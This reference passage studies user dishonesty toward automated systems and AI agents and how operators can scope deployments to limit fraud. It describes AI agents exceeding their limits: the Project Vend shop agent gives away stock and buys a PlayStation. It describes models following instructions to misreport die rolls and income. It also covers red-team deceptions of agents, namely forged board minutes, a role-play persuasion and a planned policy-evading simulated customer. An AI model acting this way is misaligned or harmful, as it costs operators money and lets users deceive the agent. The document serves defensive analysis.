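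In the same paper, 128 people imagined that a shop had mistakenly undercharged them by £200. Those dealing with an AI agent were more inclined to keep the money than those dealing with an employee (5.41 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). Both results only just pass the usual threshold for significance. A follow-up with 241 people found a difference in the same direction, but its reported averages and standard deviations are impossible on the seven-point scale it describes, so either the scale or the numbers are probably wrong. All of these choices were imagined and cost the participants nothing.

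It is unclear whether making a bot more human helps. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that humanlike features reduced dishonesty, but the recorded voice in Zurich did not. *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) found that people were more honest with a person than with a chatbot when the other party showed signs of having a mind of its own. But people in that experiment were as honest on a plain online form as in a chat with a person, which contradicts the Zurich result. Two older experiments that Maréchal and colleagues cite found no significant difference between reporting by phone and by computer.

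An operator should probably expect some extra lying when software replaces a person, without counting on the threefold difference from Zurich.

### Embarrassing facts

People can also be more honest when they feel less embarrassed. In a survey of American teenage males that Charles Turner and colleagues reported in 1998, 5.5% told an audio computer system that they had had sex with another male, compared with 1.5% who reported it on a paper questionnaire. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked about their health and feelings with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did.

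The evidence is mixed. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 22 adults disclosed more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human, although the sample was very small.

These findings are compatible with people lying more to machines about coin tosses. A person may hide heavy drinking from a doctor out of embarrassment, and software makes it easier to admit. But if admitting it means the system refuses a prescription, the patient has a practical reason to lie, and software makes lying easier too. A medical chatbot can therefore be good at taking a history but poor at deciding who gets a drug, even when it asks the same questions for both purposes.

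### Delegating the report to an AI

So far this section has covered reports made to a machine, but applicants can also use an AI to write their reports. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects honesty. Participants reported ten die rolls, each paying 1 to 6 US cents depending on the number reported. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to use one of three interfaces to instruct a simple program to report for them.

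| What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. People cheated more when their instructions were vaguer. Turning a dial towards profit let them leave the details to the program, without spelling out the lie as they would in a rule like "if 2, report 6". Agne Kajackaite, an economist outside the project, told Scientific American that nudging a machine towards a lie may damage a person's self-image less than asking for one outright.

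The 15% figure probably understates how many people were honest by ordinary standards. The researchers counted only the "maximize accuracy" setting as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. The maximum bonus was only 60 cents.

When 390 people wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with similar rates for AI and human agents. When asked to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, about 40% of human agents did so, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Language models did so about 95% of the time. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the rates were about 25% for human agents and 60% for models. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

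Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong helped only a little with most of them. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instruction, worked best. An insurer or benefits agency can't edit what an applicant types to her own AI agent. It could put a similar ban in the form the agent fills in, but a well-designed agent resists prompt injection by treating text on a website as information rather than as orders.

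Suppose a customer claiming for water damage tells her AI agent to get her as much as it can. The agent moves the date of the leak to after her policy began and describes an old carpet as new. She never decided to tell either lie, so she feels little guilt, and c falls further. If the insurer finds out, it will struggle to establish whether she intended to deceive. Michigan's benefits agency did great harm by inferring intent from mismatches in its records, and AI agents will make such mismatches more common.

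Operators could ask the applicant to confirm each decisive fact herself, such as the date of the loss and the price and age of the carpet. Her situation would then be more like that of the people who reported their own rolls than that of those who set a dial. This seems worth testing, though an agent with control of her browser could confirm these facts for her.

### The signature study that failed

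For years, asking people to sign before answering questions, rather than after, seemed like a free way to get more honest answers. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued that people who sign first have honesty in mind when they answer. They presented two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies.

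The insurer had asked customers for their odometer readings, and drivers who report fewer miles generally pay less. The forms differed only in where customers signed. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles since their previous reading, about 10% more than the 23,671 miles for those who signed at the bottom. The paper interpreted the difference as greater honesty among those who signed at the top.

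*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people in total, none of which found a benefit from signing first. One repeated the original study's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The team included all five original authors.

The team also noticed a problem in the insurance data. Before anyone signed anything, the cars in one group had been driven an average of about 75,000 miles and those in the other about 60,000. Randomly assigning more than 13,000 policies would almost never produce such a gap. At that point, the team suggested that the randomisation might have failed.

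In 2021, Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published an analysis showing very strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Many people drive a moderate distance and few drive a very long one, but in the spreadsheet every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and none was higher. People often round odometer readings to the nearest thousand, and the earlier readings showed this, but the later ones did not. Half of the rows were in a different font and closely matched rows in the first font, as if someone had copied them and added a small random number.

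The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*. Two years later, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* presented separate evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment. Data Colada did not claim to know for sure who had fabricated the insurance data.

By 2020 other researchers had cited the paper 345 times, and governments had put effort into redesigning forms. Tax authorities gained little from the redesigns. Kristal and colleagues mention a British local authority that moved the signature to the top in a trial and found no significant difference. They also mention a trial in Guatemala where an extra signature prompt did not increase tax collection. They cite one success, with vendors declaring sales to the US government, but that trial compared a signature with no signature.

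### Pledges, warnings and pre-filled answers

What a pledge says is a separate question from where people sign it. In 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played a tax game for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. So a well-worded pledge can help in a game that lasts a few minutes, but customers who click through the same pledge on every claim, as could easily happen at Lemonade, may take less notice of it.

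Warnings of checks have better evidence from real agencies. Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan pooled many trials in which tax authorities sent people letters or messages. Mentioning audits or penalties raised compliance by about 3 percentage points more than a plain reminder, while appeals to conscience or to what other taxpayers do added about 1.4 points. Many of these trials measured whether people paid a bill on time, which is easier to influence than whether they report their income truthfully.

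A warning can also backfire. In 1995, Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say it would closely examine their next returns. Compared with similar taxpayers who got no letter, people on low and middle incomes reported more income, particularly those with more opportunity to hide it, but people on high incomes reported less. Joel Slemrod and his colleagues, who analysed the trial, suggested that wealthier taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation and opened with a low offer.

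Fewer trials have involved benefit claimants. Deloitte helped New Mexico's unemployment agency design on-screen messages for them. It reported that one message, which told claimants that nine in ten people in their county reported earnings accurately, roughly doubled the reporting of earnings. Deloitte had an interest in a good result, so an independent repeat of the trial in another state would be useful.

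Pre-filled answers work differently, because they show applicants what the agency already knows. The best evidence is from Denmark, where employers and banks report most income to the tax authority, which then fills in the return. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied random audits of more than 40,000 taxpayers there. People evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income others reported and on roughly 40% of the income no one else reported. Letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income, and letters threatening a certain audit raised it more than letters threatening a 50% chance of one.

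The gap between 0.3% and 40% is far larger than the effect of any pledge or warning. Not all of it should be credited to pre-filling, since the employer's independent record would also expose a false wage on a blank form. People with income that nobody else reports may also differ from ordinary employees.

Pre-filling has its own risks when the operator has poor records. If a claimant has an undeclared cash job and the form shows only her main job, she learns that the agency doesn't know about the other one. An honest claimant may approve a wrong figure because it looks official, so Michigan's averaged weekly wages would have been unsuitable for pre-filling. It is safer to pre-fill only facts from a reliable record and ask open questions about everything else.

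### From small lies to fraud

Cheating for a few coins in experimental tasks is linked to misconduct outside the laboratory. Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which people who cheated more in such tasks also broke prison rules, misbehaved at school, missed work, dodged fares or watered down milk. The tasks are therefore reasonable tools for comparing people or two versions of a form.

These experiments are a poor way to estimate how many applicants will commit fraud. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments involving more than 44,000 people and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes changed this little, but the stakes rarely exceeded $50. A false benefit claim can bring in thousands of dollars, but it can also lead to prosecution, which should deter some people who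 would lie about a coin toss.

The studies also recruit students and survey workers, who show how ordinary users might behave on their first attempt, but not imposters who file claims under hundreds of stolen names. These participants rarely get to try again or copy a story that worked for someone else. Laboratory rates of lying could therefore be far too low for a system that pays anyone with a convincing story.

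An operator can still use the Zurich result as a stress test by asking what would happen if the share of users who lie tripled. In the invented prescription example from the start of this reference, the expected loss would rise from 3.5 to 10.5 cents per atorvastatin request and from $140 to $420 per stimulant request. The atorvastatin increase would hardly matter, but the stimulant increase could ruin the service.

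## Language-model agents facing users who lie

An operator's losses from users' lies depend on how many users lie and how many of the lies succeed. A web form accepts whatever people type, whereas an agent built on a language model can ask follow-up questions, point out contradictions and refuse, but users can also argue with it.

A language-model agent can wrongly grant a request by breaking its rules or by believing a false claim. For example, an airline might give refunds only to passengers who bought insurance. One passenger admits that he has none, says his mother is ill and gets a refund. The agent ignored its rule, which is a rule-breaking failure. Another passenger gets a refund by falsely saying that she bought insurance. The agent applied its rule correctly to a false claim, which is a false-fact failure. A wrongly granted request is a false-fact failure if the decision would have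 been right had everything the user said been true, and a rule-breaking failure otherwise.

Making the agent more obedient stops the refund to the man with the sick mother, but not the payment to the woman who lied about having insurance. Even a perfectly obedient agent will pay everyone who makes her claim if it can't look up the booking.

### A shop that gave away its stock

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, ran the experiment with Anthropic and did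 the physical work.

The customers, who were Anthropic staff, talked the agent into giving out numerous discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to argue down prices the agent had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent praised the question and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

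People hardly ever had to lie to the agent, because they could get a lower price by asking. The agent broke no definite rule by agreeing, since it had a general aim of making money and no maximum discount. It did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant ordinary requests.

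### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then made several changes at once. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and they gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a constant display of what each item had cost. The agent could now send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. They also told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and they added a second agent as its chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025).

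Because the changes overlapped, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model. Anthropic counted the compulsory research among its most effective changes. Its staff had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have helped any model running the shop.

Some of the additions should work with almost any model, because a customer can't weaken them by lying more convincingly. If a customer has to pay before the agent places an order, the shop doesn't need to judge whether he is likely to pay later. Anthropic also gave the agent no access to the payment system for purchases, so it had to go through a person to buy anything.

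The chief executive was less useful than the headline figures suggest. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than 100. Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money in spite of it. Both agents ran on the same model and had much the same weaknesses. Michigan's fraud examiners had a similar problem when they worked from the same averaged wages as the software they were meant to check.

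The agent also kept accepting claims without evidence. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them said that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent accepted this. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in. A firmer character would not have helped much, because the agent needed a count of the votes.

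### Forged board minutes at The Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal try the shop in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after the machine, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. It began with the older set-up, running on Sonnet 3.7. The system followed its rules while only a few colleagues were using it, but began breaking them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

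One reporter sent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and told the agent to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

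Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent's fixed limits were a starting balance of $1,000 and a maximum of $80 per purchase. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that maximum, so either a person approved the order or the limit did not work as described. Either way, the purchase limit did not restrict what the agent could give away.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had a second agent as chief executive. For a while it rejected price cuts and unusual orders. Then the reporter with the Soviet story produced a PDF that appeared to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added forged minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended all for-profit sales and the chief executive's approval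 powers. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

This was a false-fact failure in which the false fact was about who was in charge. If a real board had passed those resolutions, the agents would have been right to stop charging. More obedience could have made things worse, since an agent that readily defers to its board will also follow forged board resolutions. The shop's rules reached the agents as text, and a customer could supply more text that appeared to repeal them. If the checkout software had rejected any price below cost, the minutes would have had no effect on prices, even if the agents believed them.

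Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. As messages accumulated, the agent could more easily lose track of its goals. This explanation fits the 140-message conversation well, and a model with a better memory might have resisted it. It is less clear how a better memory would help an agent detect a forged PDF.

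Anthropic also said that the agent had fewer safeguards than its public models. The journalists were invited to cause trouble, risked nothing if they failed, and had a week of practice before the newer version arrived. These trials are good evidence that determined people can deceive such an agent, but they don't measure how often ordinary customers would try.

### Benchmarks with uncooperative customers

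Simulated customers let researchers repeat the same deception many times. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* adapts τ-bench, a test in which one language model plays a cooperative customer and another handles the request using a written policy and a company database. The researchers selected 20 airline requests that the policy forbids and built another 30 cases for a shop whose agent must authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the forbidden action; merely confusing the agent did not count.

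They also built a simulated customer that prepares before the conversation. One component searches the policy for rules that would block its request, and another plans a false story to satisfy them. A third lists true facts that the customer should not mention, and the last conducts the conversation. The table gives results for the airline, with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent.

| What the customer does | Succeeds on a single attempt | Succeeds at least once in four |
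|---|---|---|
| Asks, without any particular strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| Keeps repeating the request | 47.5% | 65% |
| Appeals to the agent's sympathy | 50% | 65% |
| Plans a deception around the policy | 70% | 85% |

Even without planned deception, the agent gave customers something its policy forbade in 42.5% of conversations (top row). Planning the deception raised this rate to 70%, and most of the increase came from invented facts. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component that made up the story, the rate fell to 46.6%. Removing the component that hid inconvenient truths lowered it only to 67.5%. Each rate comes from about 80 conversations, so a gap of a few points could be chance.

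The agents followed the shop's authentication rule much more reliably. Against the deceptive customer, GPT-4o broke it in 2.5% of attempts, and Qwen2.5, the weakest of the five models tested, broke it in 31.7%. This may be because the shop's agent had a tool for verifying customers and did not have to judge whether a story was true. The shop and airline requests also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

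The researchers tried three defences, all of which changed the text the agent reads. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's wishes was not enough. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply worked best, but the deceptive customer still succeeded at least once in four attempts more than 80% of the time, averaged over the five models. This is roughly what one would expect if false facts accounted for much of the customer's success, because a reminder that refunds require insurance gives the agent no information about whether this passenger has any. The researchers did not test a program that looks up the booking and blocks the cancellation if it shows no insurance.

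All five models date from 2024, and the attackers had the full policy, which real customers may not have. Newer models probably break explicit rules less often. The 2026 retail benchmark described at the start of this reference suggests that the problem persists, although its tasks are too different from the airline tasks to measure progress. Even a large improvement in following rules would mainly help against pleading, pressure and tricks like those Mindgard used on Doctronic's chatbot. An agent that follows the rules still has no reason to refuse a customer who invents a fact that satisfies them.

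### Can a language model hear a lie?

An agent with no record to check might still be able to spot a lie from the way somebody tells it, though people are poor at this. Doctors typically caught about one in ten actors posing as patients. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judging whether statements were true were right 50% to 53% of the time, and judged about three-fifths of the statements to be true.

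In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether real people in recordings were lying. Some recordings had video and others had only sound. Some of the people talked about their feelings towards friends, honestly or not, while others were asked whether they had cheated.

With the statements about friends, the model was right 57.7% of the time and, like people, tended to judge them true. With the interrogations, it judged that more than three-quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

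The model called 85.8% of the lies false, but it also called 80.5% of the honest statements false. A program that ignored the recordings and labelled a random 83% of statements as lies would do nearly as well, catching 83% of lies and recognising 17% of truths. If an agency used the model on 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 were lying, it would accuse about 43 liars and 765 honest people. Only 5.3% of its accusations would be right, compared with 5% if it accused applicants at random.

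A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The table compares that study with tests of written statements reported by Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*. They gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked about each in three ways. The GPT-3.5 figures come from the earlier work by Markowitz and Hancock.

| Model and material | Lies identified | Truths identified | Average of the two |
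|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-1.5-flash, recordings | 85.8% | 19.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5, written statements | 1.1% | 99.8% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, hotel reviews, neutral question | 33% | 92% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, hotel reviews, question mentions deception | 75% | 74% | 74.5% |

Neither the model in the top row nor GPT-3.5 could tell liars from honest people well enough to be useful. An operator worried about fraud might still prefer the model in the top row, and one worried about insulting customers might prefer GPT-3.5.

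People had been right more than 70% of the time on some of the interviews that Markowitz and Levine used, so the recordings did contain clues to who was lying. The model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was closer to real life, because it classified nearly everyone as lying when most people were honest.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether an old model or a lack of guidance explains poor lie detection. Four models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every one of 700 written statements from the standpoint of each of seven theories of deception, once with instructions alone and once with passages from academic work on the theory. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the passages made no measurable difference. If half of the statements were lies, the reported averages imply that the models recognised about 63% of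 truths and 46% of lies.

The models judged 32.2% of statements truthful under one theory and 88.1% under another, but their accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Telling an agent to be more suspicious is therefore likely to replace some false approvals with many false accusations, without making it much better at distinguishing lies from true statements.

### Why the better scores may not transfer

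o3's score of 74.5% is far above chance, but the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from people paid to write them online. A model can therefore score well by noticing differences between the two sources that have nothing to do with lying. o3's training in step-by-step reasoning does not reliably explain its score either, since DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, judged 92.5% of the same reviews to be true when asked neutrally.

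*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on recordings from real trials, where one model scored nearly 80%. But outside researchers can't know which witnesses lied and usually infer it from the court's decision, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with courts.

Systems trained to detect lies do better than language models that are simply given a question. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results from 25 years of research on written and transcribed statements. They estimated that automated detection is 74.4% accurate on average when half of the statements are lies. Careful manual methods reach about 70%, so they suggested a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Large language models did slightly worse than much simpler statistical methods, mostly when researchers used them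 without further training. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so this comparison may not apply to the newest models.

Accuracy of 74.4% would still be a poor basis for decisions about benefits or prescriptions, because most of the system's accusations would be wrong if few applicants lied. If the system were equally accurate for liars and honest people, and 5% of applicants were lying, about 13% of its accusations would be right. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem in the published results. Where nine in ten statements belonged to one category, the average system was right 83.6% of the time, less than the 90% it would have scored by always guessing the common category.

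Real applicants would probably be harder to judge than the people in these studies. Average accuracy dropped by 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a system on a new set of statements, and some systems did no better than chance when the subject changed. Only about one in eight of the research reports used fully verifiable statements. Nearly two-thirds studied invented accounts, which are little help in judging a patient who answers truthfully but doesn't mention her bruises. An applicant can also ask a language model to write her story, and the wording is then better evidence about the model than about her.

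Levine's theory of deception holds that evidence and confessions are the best ways to catch a lie, but the models in the 2026 tests had neither. A deployed agent can at least ask for evidence, so it is reasonable to follow up a suspicious answer with another question or a records check, though such an answer is a very weak reason to refuse someone.

### Testing with simulated patients and claimants

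None of the experiments above simulated a patient inventing symptoms to get a drug, or a claimant inventing a loss to get money. The airline passengers who falsely claimed to have insurance come closest, but the airline sold the insurance and could keep a record of it. Nobody has a similar record of whether a stranger's back hurts or whether she lost her coat. The airline results measure how models from 2024 behaved when they had a company database to consult, so they are weak evidence about how often lies about symptoms or losses would succeed.

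A more relevant test could use pairs of simulated patients who tell the agent the same story, which is true for one and false for the other according to notes hidden from the agent. An agent that sees only the conversation can't tell the two apart except by luck, however intelligent or obedient it is. The tester would then repeat each pair with an independent record available, such as a dispensing history, and count false approvals and false accusations separately. Any improvement would show how much the record helps, and a lack of improvement would suggest that the record misses this kind of lie or that the agent isn't using it.

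Such a test would also need stories that vary as real ones do, since liars make mistakes that a good follow-up question might expose. Language models may be poor stand-ins for human liars because they might lie too smoothly or admit the truth too readily. Paid human testers would be slower but would have a reason to lie well.

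## Setting a deployment's scope by motive: what the cases show

Testers with a reason to lie can find false stories that deceive an AI system, but an operator still has to choose which requests the system will handle. The best evidence to guide that choice comes from services whose users have already lied to them.

| Service | Value of a lie to the user | Cost of making it | Independent record | Penalty in practice | Who bears a false approval | What happened |
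|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prescription renewals, Utah | Usually small: 90 days of a non-controlled drug, or a skipped visit | Answering "no" | Dispensing history, but little about health | Almost none | Mainly the patient | The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests; nobody measured lying |
| Done's stimulant prescriptions | High: amphetamine to use or sell | Almost nothing | State databases, where a patient with one prescriber looks normal | Prison for two executives | Patients, families and insurers | More than 37 million pills |
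| Weight-loss injections, Britain | High for people who don't qualify | A false weight on a form | GP records, sometimes old | A refusal, then another pharmacy | The buyer | The regulator required independent checks of weight |
| Michigan benefits, 2013–15 | Weeks of payments | Leaving out wages | Quarterly wage reports, which the software averaged | Up to four times the overpayment | Employers, who fund the benefits | The state reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed |
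| Michigan benefits, 2020 | Thousands of dollars | Little, since claimants certified themselves | None for the self-employed | Charges against 54 people by the end of 2021 | Taxpayers and employers | About 30% of payments were probably fraudulent |
| Instant insurance claims | The price of the item | Near zero with generated images | Some shop, vet and phone-network records | Usually a refused claim or a cancelled policy | The insurer | Lemonade automates about 55% of claims; the share of lies is unknown |
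| Anthropic's AI-run shop | Free goods and discounts | A message or a forged PDF | None for the claims that fooled it | None | The shop | The agents gave away stock |

Penalties were weak in most of these cases. Michigan imposed heavy ones before 2015, but on honest and dishonest claimants alike. An operator should probably assume that F is close to zero until it has collected some penalties, regardless of the penalties in its terms of service.

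Independent records made more difference if someone consulted them routinely and read them correctly. Probable fraud in Michigan fell sharply after the agency restored several checks at the same time, and prescription databases reduced signs of opioid misuse only where states required clinicians to consult them.

The cases differ most in who bears the loss from a false approval. An insurer that pays a false claim loses its own money, so it has a reason to keep its bot's limits low. A pharmacy, by contrast, profits when it sells an injection to someone who lied about her weight. Where operators profit from false approvals, someone else needs to set the scope, as Utah did for its pilot and Britain's pharmacy regulator partly did.

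These cases are a weak basis for estimating how much lying a given V will produce, because several of the services became well known when something went wrong, and they differ in many ways besides motive. They do give good reason to avoid automating a valuable approval that users can get with a lie that is easy to tell and that nobody checks.

### From motive to scope

Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, propose building limits on AI use into the systems themselves. Under their proposal, an organisation would withhold an AI system's help when the system is uncertain, when a particular member of staff would do better without it, or when a general policy forbids it. For example, a law firm might allow a chatbot for internal research but not for advice to clients.

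They were writing about staff who use AI. Uncertainty is a poor trigger when the danger is a lying applicant, because a rehearsed story often fits the guidelines better than an honest one. The system may therefore be most confident about the requests that should worry the operator most, so the operator has to assess motive separately, before the system sees any requests. It can do so in five steps.

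1. **List what each approval gives the user.** This includes gains other than money, such as avoiding an appointment. The list should name products and amounts, because broad categories can mislead. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Utah's pilot excluded pain medications, but the signed formulary included ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache drug containing a barbiturate.
2. **Estimate V.** Resale prices are a starting point for drugs. For benefits, the operator can multiply the weekly payment by the number of weeks before the next real check. For insurance, it can use the largest claim the system would pay. The estimate should reflect the people who want the thing most, since they are the likeliest to lie.
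3. **Mark each decisive fact as self-report or independent record.** The operator should also ask what the record leaves out. Doctronic's co-founder said that its database connects to about 95% of pharmacies, according to Healthesystems. A patient who wants to hide a second drug could collect it from one of the others.
4. **Estimate the losses from false approvals and false accusations.** Delays for honest users belong in the estimate too.
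5. **Choose what the system may do with each kind of request.** The choices below can be combined.

| Choice | Requests it suits |
|---|---|
| Automate | A lie gains almost nothing, or independent records settle every decisive fact |
| Cap | A small payment meets the urgent need, and the rest can wait |
| Require a record | Most honest users have the record, and someone can help those who don't |
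| Audit | A closer look would expose the lie, and a caught liar loses something |
| Escalate | A person can get evidence that the system can't |
| Exclude | Nobody can check the decisive fact at a reasonable cost, and a false approval does serious harm |

### A worked example: a city hardship fund

A hypothetical city fund for people on low incomes wants an AI system to handle requests for a discounted bus pass, a grant to replace a broken fridge, and help with overdue rent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

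| | Bus pass | Fridge grant | Overdue rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful lie | $60 | $400 | $3,000 |
| Decisive fact | The applicant receives a state benefit | Her fridge broke | She owes rent because she lost income |
| Where the fact comes from | The state's benefit roll | Self-report | Her landlord, and wage reports that arrive months late |
| Share of requests that are lies | 1% | 10% | 10% |
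| Share of lies that succeed | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| Expected loss per request if automated | 3 cents | $36 | $150 |

The fund can automate bus pass applications. The software looks up each applicant on the benefit roll, and a person helps anyone whose name doesn't match.

In the overdue-rent case, refusing everyone whose wage reports show no drop in income could do more harm than the lies. Suppose the reports are too old to show the drop for 20% of honest applicants, or 18% of all requests. If a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm on average, because some of these applicants lose their homes, the expected harm from the rule is $360 per request, compared with an expected loss of $150 from lies.

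Escalation is a better choice for rent. A caseworker can phone the landlord and ask for a recent payslip. If this costs $60 and cuts the share of lies that succeed from 50% to 10%, it prevents an average of $120 in losses per request. The fund can also pay the landlord directly, so a tenant who invents a debt gets no cash unless the landlord is helping her.

The fridge grant is a good candidate for a cap. Suppose the fund visits a random 10% of applicants before paying, a visit always exposes a lie, and getting caught costs the liar $600, mostly in lost access to future grants. Faking a photograph takes effort worth $10. A $400 lie then earns 0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $600 − $10 = $290 on average. The fund would have to visit 39% of applicants to remove this profit, by the audit-rate formula. At $80 a visit, the visits would cost about $31 per request.

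Instead, the AI system could pay $75 immediately, for food and a cool box, and hold the other $325 until a repairer confirms that the fridge is beyond repair. Someone who lies to get the $75 would then lose $2.50 on average (0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $600 − $10). Even if a tenth of applicants lie, the automatic payments lose an average of only $6.75 per request. The repairer's report still costs money, and honest applicants have to wait for most of the grant.

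The cap changes the incentive because F and c stay the same when the payment shrinks. If the only penalty were four times the false claim, as with Michigan's larger overpayments, cutting the payment from $400 to $75 would also cut the penalty from $1,600 to $300. If the lie cost nothing to prepare, the fund would need to audit 20% of requests at either amount. A cap would still limit the size of each loss, but it would not make lying less profitable per dollar.

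### When small claims add up

A weakness of the $75 cap is that someone who has faked the photograph once can reuse it, so her second lie has no preparation cost. She gains 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $600 = $7.50 from it on average. That is not much for the risk, but a person who applies every month and never gets caught collects $900 in a year, more than twice the price of the fridge.

Repeating the lie is far more profitable when she uses other people's names. If she applies in the name of a cousin who never intended to use the fund, losing the cousin's access might cost her only $50, and each lie would then earn her $62.50.

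The fund therefore also needs a yearly limit for each household and an identity check strong enough to enforce it. Software can compare new photographs with old ones, which catches someone who reuses a photograph but not someone who submits a new one each month. A few honest households will reach the limit because their fridge and cooker failed in the same year, and a caseworker should decide those requests.

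An operator can also use verified identity to decide who may ask. For example, an AI developer might offer a model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards only to security companies and research laboratories that apply for it. Requiring an application raises c, since an impostor needs a convincing organisation as well as a story. It probably raises F too, because a real organisation could lose its access and reputation. But a verified employee of a real laboratory can still lie about her purpose, and a capable researcher without an institution may not qualify.

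### Automatic approval with human refusals

A common compromise is to let software approve straightforward requests and have people handle any that might be refused. California has written part of this into law for health insurance. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny or modify a provider's request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Other staff at the insurer may approve requests.

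The law also bars insurers from using AI tools to "deny, delay or modify" care on those grounds, as the law firm Proskauer explains. That list doesn't include approval, but the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity for qualified professionals. It is therefore less clear how far an insurer may let software approve treatment by itself.

This arrangement protects honest users. If Michigan had required an examiner to make every fraud finding, based on proper evidence, far fewer people would have been falsely accused. The arrangement also accounts for some mistakes doing more harm than others, since a patient wrongly refused an operation may suffer more than an insurer that pays for an unnecessary one.

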